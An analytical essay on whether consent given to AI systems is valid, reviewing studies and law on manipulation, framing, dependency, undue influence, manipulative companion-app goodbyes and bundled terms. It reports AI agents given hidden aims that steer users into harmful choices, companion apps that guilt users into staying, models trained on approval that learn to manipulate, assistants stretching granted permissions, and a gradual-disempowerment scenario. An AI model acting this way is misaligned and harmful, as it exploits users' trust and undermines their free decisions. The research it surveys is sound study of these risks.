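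The list of strategies made almost no difference to these rates. A developer could build such an agent without expertise in psychology, just by giving it a hidden aim. Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful. In the money problems, 86.8% found the agent with only a hidden aim helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although Sabour and colleagues hadn't asked about motives directly.

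The agent with strategies seems to have relied little on outright invention. Fabricated information made up 3.9% of its responses about money and 1.9% of those about emotions, while making people feel good accounted for 45.8% of its responses about emotions. But some of the harmful options were products that didn't exist, so the experiment doesn't completely separate manipulation from lying. The choices were also hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people at risk of distress, who might have been easier to manipulate.

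Shen and colleagues found much smaller effects in a larger study. They had 1,035 people in the US and Britain choose an everyday question and discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or prosocial, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

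When the model had a hidden incentive, people's beliefs moved an average of 5.8 points in the direction it was pushing, compared with 1.4 points when it had none. This is a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.20). Harmful incentives moved beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial ones had roughly no effect or moved them slightly the other way. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the prosocial statements, which left less room for their beliefs to move. That seems likely, so the result doesn't show that harmful arguments are inherently more convincing.

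The study offers little support for the fear that personal data makes an AI much more persuasive. A model with harmful incentives moved beliefs by 10.4 points when it had a profile of the user, compared with 9.7 without one. Language models were also only moderately good at predicting how far a given person's belief would move, and they underestimated the shifts. A system that can't predict this well will choose its wording less precisely than the systems in the thought experiments, at least for now. A change in belief also doesn't guarantee consent, since someone may move 10 points towards thinking that an app deserves her data and still refuse to hand it over.

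### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI adds anything new or people are simply easy to persuade. They compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human.

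In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. Shifts in opinion are measured relative to a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people recruited online shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research, but AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

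The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to about their own message length and writing speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

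The advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at spotting errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

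An AI could satisfy a rule of informed consent, which requires more disclosure, by giving the person many facts. But those facts would also be its most effective means of persuading her, and she would probably come away feeling well informed.

The fourth experiment comes closest to consent because people had to give something up. After a conversation about Save the Children, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

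When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again, after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is fairly reassuring for elections, since a campaign would have to keep persuading people until they voted. It is less reassuring for consent, because a person has to stay persuaded only long enough to click, and the system can then act on a permission she would no longer give.

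The experiments provide only limited evidence about requests for consent. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy discussions, and £1 is a small loss. People might resist harder if an AI asked for their medical records, or trust it more if they had used it every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently in speech or face to face.

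### Does manipulation without lies void consent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. Others define it as trickery that leads someone to adopt a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or another faulty state of mind. A third group counts pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging and guilt trips, as manipulation.

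Whether the survival frame counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. The frame relies on a quirk in how people weigh gains and losses, so it interferes with their reasoning. But a patient who hears that 90 in 100 people survive has no false belief, and nobody has pressured her.

The philosopher Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024), argues that consent is still valid when framing has influenced it. Logically equivalent frames contain the same information, so choosing one doesn't deceive anybody. He gives the example of a furniture seller who says that 90% of his couches last over five years, because he knows that saying "10% don't" would sell fewer. Few people would deny that the customer consented to buy the couch. If framing did void consent, the way many restaurants display their menus would void it too.

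Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, accepts that framing is harmless in ordinary shopping but argues that it can undermine consent in medicine. A man can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, but his consent to surgery may be invalid if the surgeon didn't tell him the risks. The standard is higher in medicine because the stakes are greater and patients can't easily find and evaluate the facts themselves. Chwang argues that the same reasons count against framing. A patient who would agree to surgery if told it had a 90% chance of survival, but refuse if told it had a 10% chance of death, is reasoning inconsistently, which undermines his choice much as ignorance does.

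Chwang also answers the argument that consent rules exist only to stop coercion and deception, and so don't apply to framing. Someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood hasn't coerced or deceived her, but her consent is clearly invalid. I find this reply convincing, though drunkenness affects nearly all of a person's judgment, while a frame affects one comparison.

According to Chwang, Jason Hanna argues that if a change of wording can reverse someone's answer, consent may matter less than we thought. Luke Gelinas replies in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015) that being prone to such reversals doesn't by itself invalidate the consent a person actually gives.

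### Every request has some frame

A doctor has to describe the risk somehow. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first, and Director notes that the order can also change people's decisions. Some defenders of deliberate framing conclude that it can't be manipulative, since the patient will be influenced whatever the doctor does.

Every request has some frame, but that doesn't entitle an asker to pick the one that works best for the asker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but he still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

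Director accepts the point about Jones but concludes that if Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully. Likewise, a doctor who can't avoid influencing a patient should influence him towards whatever best achieves the patient's own goals. Director assumes that the doctor acts in good faith and takes account of what the patient wants.

That assumption fails for an AI that gains from a particular answer. Director's view still wouldn't make the AI's framing acceptable, since he thinks doctors have a duty to benefit their patients and may not use framing to lead them into harm. But he considers breaking this duty a separate wrong that leaves the consent valid. On his view, then, a consent requirement alone can't protect people from framing that serves the AI's interests, and designers would have to add a duty to act in the person's interests. On Chwang's view, the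 requirement does protect people in high-stakes cases, but only if somebody can remove the framing's effect. Chwang proposes debiasing, but Director doubts that it works.

Anyone asking for consent has to frame the choice somehow, but they don't have to pick the frame for its effect on the answer. A hospital could toss a coin to decide whether each patient sees survival or mortality figures. At the rates found in the lung cancer experiment, about 31% of patients would choose radiation, and some of them would still have answered differently if the coin had landed the other way. The coin wouldn't make their choices more consistent, but it would stop the hospital from steering them, which matters if steering is what makes framing wrong.

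Much of what a persuasive AI does also falls outside this debate, because Director's argument covers only logically equivalent descriptions. He couldn't use it to defend an assistant that mentions the interest rate but omits the withdrawal fee, since that assistant has given less information. The 37 claims of a persuasive chatbot are also a selection from everything it could have said on the subject.

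Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is the right thing to look for. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choice, and so doesn't take away their autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. A designer who agreed with Gibert would list those rights instead of trying to define manipulation, perhaps including a right to hear the facts that count against consenting.

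### AI in seeking consent to research

These questions are likely to become practical in medical research. Researchers need many people to agree, explaining a trial takes time, and many participants misunderstand what they have joined. An AI could explain the consent form in plain language and answer questions for as long as the person liked. The health-law scholar Jennifer Bard has nevertheless called for a moratorium on using AI to obtain consent to research.

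There is some evidence that a computer can explain a consent form better than a person can. In *Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients with Low Health Literacy* (2009), Timothy Bickmore and colleagues had an animated character explain the consent form for an imaginary genetic research project. They compared this with a human explanation and with reading the form alone. Among people with adequate health literacy, those given the character's explanation understood the form best. People with limited health literacy understood it poorly with all three methods.

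People at every level of literacy were also most willing to sign in the version with the character. This could be good news if confusion had led people to refuse the other versions. It could also mean that they liked the character or felt less able to object to it. The result is hardest to see as good news for people with limited literacy, because they became more willing to sign without understanding the form well.

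The technology was much simpler than a modern chatbot, which could probably explain and persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility for politics, that AI persuasion might leave people better informed if its claims are accurate and people can absorb them. In their experiments, accuracy varied widely between models.

These findings support a moratorium on AI that asks patients to sign more strongly than a moratorium on AI that explains the trial. Patients can get most of the benefit if a chatbot answers their questions and a person with no stake in recruitment then asks for their decision. Some risk would remain, since the chatbot could have already determined what they decide. Studies of such a system should therefore measure how many people refuse as well as how much they understand.

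### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group.

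A separate provision, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It might not cover an AI that identifies lonely or trusting people from the way they write, because the provision lists neither trait.

The ban applies to a system whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company isn't exempt just because it never meant its chatbot to manipulate anyone. The Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. This helps in regulating systems that learn manipulation from feedback, although lawyers may still argue over whether a technique that nobody chose can be "purposefully" manipulative.

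The harm threshold in Article 5 excludes many cases of defective consent. If an assistant manipulates a user into sharing her calendar and nothing bad follows, or into a medical check-up that does her good, the article doesn't apply. An unwanted subscription of a few pounds a month would probably not be significant harm to any one customer, even if an AI sold it to a million people. The preamble allows for harms that accumulate over time, which may help someone a system manipulates repeatedly.

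The preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An AI that gets people to agree by choosing the more attractive of two true descriptions could therefore argue that advertisers have long done the same.

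## Consent through dependency

A shop owner keeps her accounts with the help of a local bookkeeper, which is worth 8 points to her. A software company offers to have its AI do the accounts in return for access to her customers' records. She would rather keep the records private, so the offer is worth only 5 points to her and she refuses. Two years later the company makes the same offer and she accepts. By then she has been using its free invoicing tool, which saves her files in a format no other program reads, and the bookkeeper has lost so many clients that he has closed, so her best alternative is now worth 3 points.

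She understands the offer, nobody has threatened her, and accepting is reasonable, since 5 is better than 3. Accepting leaves her with 2 more than she has when the company asks, but 3 less than she had when she first refused.

If the company chose the file format to trap her, it extracted her consent by cornering her. If the bookkeeper had simply retired, the offer, the numbers and her answer would all have been the same, but the company might have done nothing wrong. The two cases differ in why the value of her alternative fell to 3, which a record of the request doesn't cover. Asking her again in private wouldn't reveal the reason either, because she would keep saying yes as long as the alternative was worth 3.

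Suppose a customer refuses an offer worth 5 to her because her alternative is worth 8. The company can get her to accept by raising the offer above 8 or by pushing her alternative below 5, for example by storing her files in a format that is awkward to use elsewhere. If the better offer costs the company 4 per customer and the file format costs it 1, a system that searches for the cheapest way to get a yes will choose the file format. It can then make the offer worse too, because a customer whose alternative is worth 3 will accept an offer worth 3.1.

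### Practical, emotional and epistemic dependence

The shop owner's dependence is practical, because she has lost the skills and services she would need to manage without the AI. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues expect people to rely on AI assistants for essential daily tasks in many areas of life, so that a single failure could be highly disruptive. Existing tools such as navigation apps mostly do one job each, but someone who leaves a general assistant may have to find new ways to manage her calendar, keep her accounts and write to the council all at once. A replacement also has to learn about her from scratch. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that the personal data used to tailor an assistant may make that assistant harder to give up or replace.

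Emotional dependence makes leaving painful even when an equally good service is available. Suppose a rival companion app would be worth 8 to someone, but her grief at giving up her present companion would subtract 5. Her alternative is then worth 3, as low as the shop owner's. Manzini and Keeling's paper describes users of Replika, a companion app, who felt they had lost a best friend when the company discontinued some of the companions' features. A company that can cause this much distress by changing its product can ask users for a great deal in return for not changing it.

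Epistemic dependence means that the AI is the person's main source of advice, including advice about the AI itself. An assistant in this position can manufacture consent without changing the person's actual alternatives. If it tells her that the bookkeeper is unreliable and she has no other way to find out, she will treat an alternative worth 8 as though it were worth 3. The assistant could also do this by mistake. Manzini et al. (2024) point out that people's trust in an assistant may not match its actual abilities or goals. A user who checks nearly everything through the assistant will have trouble discovering the mismatch.

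The three kinds of dependence can reinforce each other. A person who has stopped seeing friends because she prefers her companion app has fewer people to ask whether the app is good for her.

### When the law calls pressure duress

Courts have had to decide whether people can escape agreements they made because their alternatives were poor. In English law, a party claiming economic duress must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that the pressure caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative. The shop owner might prove that she had no reasonable alternative, but she would find it much harder to show that the pressure was illegitimate.

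The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agent, sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan, and the airline operated all the flights. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the airline could end their arrangement with one month's notice. After a dispute over unpaid commission, the agent signed a new contract that gave up its claims. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent later said it would otherwise have gone out of business.

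The agent lost its case against the airline. English law has no general doctrine against unequal bargaining power, and a monopoly supplier is allowed to set harsh terms. Lord Hodge, who gave the main judgment, considered it significant that there was no finding that the airline had used reprehensible means to make the agent more vulnerable.

He contrasted this with *The Cenk K*, in which a ship's owners had agreed to carry scrap metal to China but broke the contract by hiring the ship to someone else. They promised the customers a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customers didn't look for another vessel. Once it was too late to find one, the owners offered the substitute on condition that the customers give up all claims for the delay. The customers accepted under protest, and the arbitrators and the judge held that this was duress. The owners' broken promises had made refusing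 the offer a worse option for the customers.

An AI company would be in a similar position if it promised customers that they could always take their files elsewhere, waited until those customers had dismissed their bookkeepers, and then refused to keep the promise unless they handed over more data. A company that merely built a very good product and later raised the price would be closer to the airline.

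The analogy is imperfect. Lord Hodge discussed two modern cases in which one side had manoeuvred the other into a weak position, and in both the victims were giving up legal claims they already had. The shop owner may have no such claim against the software company. The court's caution applies particularly to deals between businesses, though, so a private user might get more protection. But duress requires pressure, and a person may agree to almost anything an adviser suggests without feeling pressured.

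### Undue influence and the AI adviser

The doctrine of undue influence addresses that situation by letting a court set aside an agreement because one party abused the other's trust or dependence, even if nobody made a threat. The main modern statement of the doctrine is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home to a bank as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had unduly influenced her.

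Undue influence is a question of fact, and the person who alleges it has to prove it. What happened inside a marriage is hard to prove, so the courts accept indirect evidence. The claimant can show that she relied on the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that the transaction "calls for explanation". The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it.

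For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes that one party had influence over the other, and no one can dispute it. The law doesn't presume this for husbands and wives, and dealings between a bank and its customer don't normally involve the necessary trust. An AI that manages someone's money could resemble either the solicitor or the bank. If courts didn't extend the presumption to it, the user would have to prove that she relied on it, which her chat history might make fairly easy. Since software can't be sued, her claim would have to be against the company, whose staff may never have known that the conversation took place. The doctrine would fit such a claim awkwardly because it concerns people who abuse the influence they have acquired.

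The presumption of undue influence arises only when a transaction calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls, with whom the other judges agreed, said it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every birthday present from a child to a parent. The classic suspicious case is a gift too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. By this standard, a user's payment of £10 a month to her AI adviser needs no explanation, but if she moves her whole pension into a fund owned by the adviser's developer, the developer should have to explain the transfer.

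Requests for data and access are harder to judge, because they have no price and often come in small steps. The user may let the assistant read her email in March, answer it in June and sign documents in October. Each step looks ordinary, although granting all that access at once would have seemed extraordinary. What counts as ordinary also depends on what other people do. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts didn't usually call for explanation, partly because wives often gave such guarantees for good reasons. If millions of people hand their affairs to an assistant, one more won't look suspicious, even if all of them depend on it too much.

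The shift in the burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the doctrine for AI. In an 1881 case, a father in financial trouble had persuaded his inexperienced children to use their inheritance as security for his debts. There was no direct evidence of pressure, but the father didn't come to court to explain himself, and the children won. An AI company holds the conversation logs, test results and training records, while the user has little beyond her own memory, so it makes sense for the company to have to produce the evidence. If it can't explain why its model recommended a particular fund, that would count against the company under this rule. The explanation also has to be stronger when the transaction is worse for the user.

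### What independent advice can repair

The banks in *Etridge* stood to gain from the wives' signatures, though the banks themselves hadn't influenced the wives. The Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. It should write to her directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, and send that solicitor the relevant facts about her husband's finances. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home or become bankrupt, tell her that the decision is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead.

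A solicitor who thinks the guarantee is a bad idea should tell the wife so, but she may still sign it unless it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. The Lords didn't claim that this advice would free every wife from her husband's influence, since a person can understand exactly what she is giving away and still be acting under someone else's control.

The advice can also become a ritual. Counsel for the wives argued that solicitors' advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the system was "a charade". The Law Society's *Undue influence* says that many negligence claims arose because solicitors treated their role as little more than a formality. Even so, the arrangement has lasted, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025) describes the *Etridge* rules as familiar to lawyers and bankers for almost 25 years.

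These rules fit best when an AI assistant persuades its user to buy something from another company. The assistant has influence like the husband's, and the seller, like the bank, gains from the agreement and can require the user to get independent advice first. When the assistant's own developer gains, no outside company has a reason to require that advice.

The user's adviser would also need facts that only the developer has, such as what the system does with her records. If the adviser were a second chatbot, it might run on the same model as the first. The Lords allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, largely because hiring a separate one would often add significantly to the cost. An assistant asks for access far more often than a family mortgages its home, so the user would have to pay for advice more often.

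The doctrine of undue influence offers a weaker remedy for permissions that take effect at once. A court can cancel a guarantee so that a wife keeps her house, but it can't undo what a company has already learned from someone's medical records.

### What happens when people say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. A language model, rather than a real user, chatted with the app for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now".

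Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. Others ignored the goodbye, or described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Unlike Flourish, the other five sold premium features, which suggests that the manipulation depends more on what the companies want than on the technology.

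De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message, and got either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They were free to leave at that point. Those who got the polite goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who got the most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages.

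Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. Most still wanted to leave but gave the app more of their time anyway, which resembles extracted consent on a small scale.

In a further study, the curiosity hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Five minutes is too short for anyone to become dependent, so the experiments are weaker evidence about dependence than they may seem. They do show that an app can make leaving harder before any attachment has formed. They also suggest that customers won't reliably punish an app for doing this. In a final study, people who read the curiosity hook were no more inclined to give up the app than people who read a neutral reply, although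 needy and controlling replies put people off considerably.

### A month with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied attachment over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5.

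Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, those who used the engaging voice were slightly less dependent on it than those who used text. People who had personal conversations were also slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. These results don't support the simple view that a warmer chatbot makes people more dependent.

However, comparing people with similar usage may hide part of the effect. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and people who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month more dependent on it. If the extra time caused the extra dependence, the engaging voice could have increased dependence by keeping people talking longer, while reducing it in another way.

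This trial can't establish whether time was the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned each person a voice and topic but let people decide how long to talk. Those who were already becoming attached may have talked more. Heavier users also spent less time with other people. The alternatives example would lead us to expect this if the chatbot was crowding out friends, but lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and average use was little more than the required five minutes. Dependence was low near the start, at an average of 1.45, so the results may not apply well to people who talk to a companion for hours every evening.

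### Asking the AI for permission

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two co-authors looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Of the four, only Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They used automated ratings to find conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards.

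Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis.

In one pattern, users called the AI "Master" or a similar title, asked "can I" and "may I" about everyday decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. They were asking permission from a system that is supposed to need theirs. If it then asked one of these users for access to her bank account, an observer could learn very little from her yes about what she wanted. In another pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things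 like "it wasn't me".

Users who rated these conversations rated them more favourably than average. A company that trains its models on approval could therefore encourage deference unintentionally, much as the models trained by Williams and Carroll learned to manipulate simulated users. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and who submits feedback may have changed.

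The study examined single conversations, so it couldn't follow a person whose alternatives shrank over a year. None of the three studies measured whether people lost practical skills, so the shop owner's kind of dependence lacks comparable evidence.

### Doctors, employers and the tug captain

People depend on doctors and employers, but most of the consent they give them is valid. A patient with diabetes needs her insulin and can't judge the prescription herself, yet nobody thinks her consent to treatment is invalid. If dependence alone made consent invalid, the people who most need help couldn't validly consent to it.

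This objection defeats any rule that treats all dependent people as unable to consent, but it doesn't show that dependence makes no difference. The law presumes that a doctor has influence over a patient, so courts are suspicious of a large gift to the doctor but not of a reasonable fee. They treat employers similarly. In a 1997 case, a junior employee with no shares in the company had given a bank an unlimited guarantee of the company's debts, secured on her flat. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have been on its guard. Nobody would have questioned her agreement to work an extra shift. Doctors also have professional duties to their patients, and a patient can usually get a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the first doctor's interests.

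A more promising reply is that three things determine how much dependence undermines consent: who created the dependence, whether the person can leave, and who gains if they agree. Each matters, but none settles the question alone.

Creating dependence is often innocent. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has a satellite navigation device, and they don't count this as a loss of power over her life. A translation app that is so good that its user forgets her French hasn't wronged her. Conversely, an asker can exploit a dependence that it did nothing to create. In a salvage case from 1903, a ship's captain in an emergency had to accept a tug captain's extortionate price. The court drastically reduced it, although the emergency wasn't the tug captain's doing. (Lord Hodge notes that the ruling may depend on special features of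 maritime law.)

The patient with gangrene can validly consent to amputation without having a decent alternative, so the possibility of leaving can't be essential to valid consent. It isn't always enough to make consent valid, either. The people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment could end the conversation by clicking a button, and many stayed to answer. The shop owner can leave too, if she is willing to type in two years of accounts by hand. A company that says its customers are free to go may mean only that it won't stop them, but the validity of their consent depends on how much they would have after leaving.

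Consent deserves suspicion when the asker gains from it, but the gain doesn't prove that the consent was improperly obtained. Doctors, for example, earn fees from treatments that their patients need. A court can also find undue influence in an agreement that did not harm the influenced party, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Etridge*. An AI that leaves someone no real choice but to eat a healthier diet has made the decision for her, even if it gains nothing.

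Another possible test is whether the person would have agreed if her alternatives had not become worse. The shop owner would have refused. But the patient with gangrene would also have refused an amputation while her leg was healthy, so the test rules out valid consent unless it is limited to cases where the asker made the alternatives worse. Even then, the asker may have done so only by offering something better. The case against accepting the person's yes is strongest when the asker worsened her alternatives by means it would have had to hide from her, such as a broken promise or a deliberately awkward file format. Where that is hard to establish, the asker's gain and the person's lack of a decent way out are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the asker, as courts do with trusted advisers.

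### When nobody in particular caused the fall

Sometimes everyone's alternatives to consenting get worse, and no single party asking for consent is responsible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies. As AI systems take over more of the work in the economy, culture and other central institutions, those institutions would need people less, and people would lose influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Ordinary competition would be enough to cause it, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

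A small model shows how valid consent could leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 translators each earn 8 by working without AI. Anyone who adopts an AI assistant earns an extra 0.5 but lowers the going rate, which costs each of the others 0.05. Every translator is better off accepting the assistant, whatever the others do. Once all 100 have accepted it, each earns 8 + 0.5 − (99 × 0.05) = 3.55, which is less than before, even though they all gave free and informed consent.

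The consent requirement fails here because each person who consents harms others who weren't asked. A translator who adopts the assistant gains 0.5, while the other 99 lose a total of 4.95. Their customers may gain more from cheap translation than the translators lose, so the outcome may not be bad for society. But Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with influence than income, and a group whose work nobody needs has less bargaining power when it wants something changed.

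Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those users let their assistants make value judgments for them, and outdo everyone who doesn't, important work could reflect people's values less and less while humans still appeared to be doing it.

This is an argument about where present incentives could lead, and nobody has measured the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because people who are losing their livelihoods may strike, or vote for restrictions, long before they lose the ability to do so.

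Kulveit and colleagues call for measures including international coordination and comprehensive regulation. Individual refusals probably wouldn't be enough, because in the model a translator who rejects the assistant after the other 99 have accepted it earns 3.05 instead of 3.55.

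## Consent through bundled terms and stretched permissions

A company can get permission for something its users dislike by attaching it to something they want. Suppose a user rates having an AI assistant at 8 points and letting the company train future models on her private messages at −3. If the company asks about the two separately, she takes the assistant and refuses the training. If it offers both or nothing, she accepts, because 8 − 3 still leaves her with 5. This is bundled consent, and it works for any clause she rates above −8, so a more useful assistant lets the company impose worse terms.

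A company or its AI can also stretch a permission it already has. If a user lets the assistant read her messages to find a restaurant booking, and it later reads them to estimate her income, it has treated permission for one task as general permission to read her messages. With both bundled terms and stretched permissions, the record contains real consent, and the dispute is about how much that consent covers.

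### Terms that almost nobody reads

The user in the example knew about the training clause. More often, the unwanted part of a bundle is in the standard terms, which a company offers unchanged to every customer. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for retail software opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

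Researchers have tested an argument economists often use against regulating standard terms, that a few careful readers protect everyone else because sellers who want their business have to offer decent terms to all. But if two shoppers in 1,000 read the terms and a bad clause drives both away, the seller loses 0.2% of its customers. The clause is still profitable if it brings in more money than those customers would have. A journalist who reads the terms can do more damage, but a company may have to annoy a lot of people before a journalist takes an interest.

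In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people would accept extreme terms without noticing them. They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. The policy would have taken roughly half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average. The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 93% agreed to the terms, and by the researchers' count 98% missed these clauses. Students in a university study may have assumed that somebody had checked the site, but people make similar assumptions about well-known companies.

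On Bromwich and Millum's view, these students could still have given valid consent without reading the policies, as long as they had a fair opportunity to read them. But someone who uses 100 services with policies as long as NameDrop's would need about 50 hours to read them all. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave a more realistic account, in which people who sign a standard form agree specifically to the few terms they discussed, such as the price, and give a general assent to any other terms that aren't unreasonable or indecent. On this account, the NameDrop students agreed to join a social network but not to give up their children.

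### Terms a court won't enforce

The doctrine of unconscionability lets American courts strike out terms that go beyond what Llewellyn thought people assented to. The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1965. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit from Walker-Thomas since 1957. She supported seven children on $218 a month from the government, and the shop knew this when it sold her a stereo for $514.95 in 1962. When she fell behind on the payments, the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

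It relied on an obscure clause that spread each payment across all her purchases. Suppose a customer owes $100 on a bed and $400 on a stereo, and pays $50. The shop credits $10 to the bed and $40 to the stereo, so she doesn't finish paying for the bed until she has also finished paying for the stereo. Williams had paid about $1,400 towards goods worth $1,800 and could still have lost all of them.

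The court held that a judge may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It said unconscionability generally includes both a lack of meaningful choice for one party and terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to establish the facts. A dissenting judge urged caution, noting that people on welfare may need credit and that shops willing to lend to them take a risk.

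The second part of the test is useful for AI because it covers the terms themselves as well as how the company obtained agreement. In the opening example, the company could attach any term that left the user worse off by less than 8. A doctrine like this limits how bad the terms can be, however good the assistant is. But a court applies it only after somebody brings a case, and few users would sue over a clause they have never read.

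### Separate questions in European law

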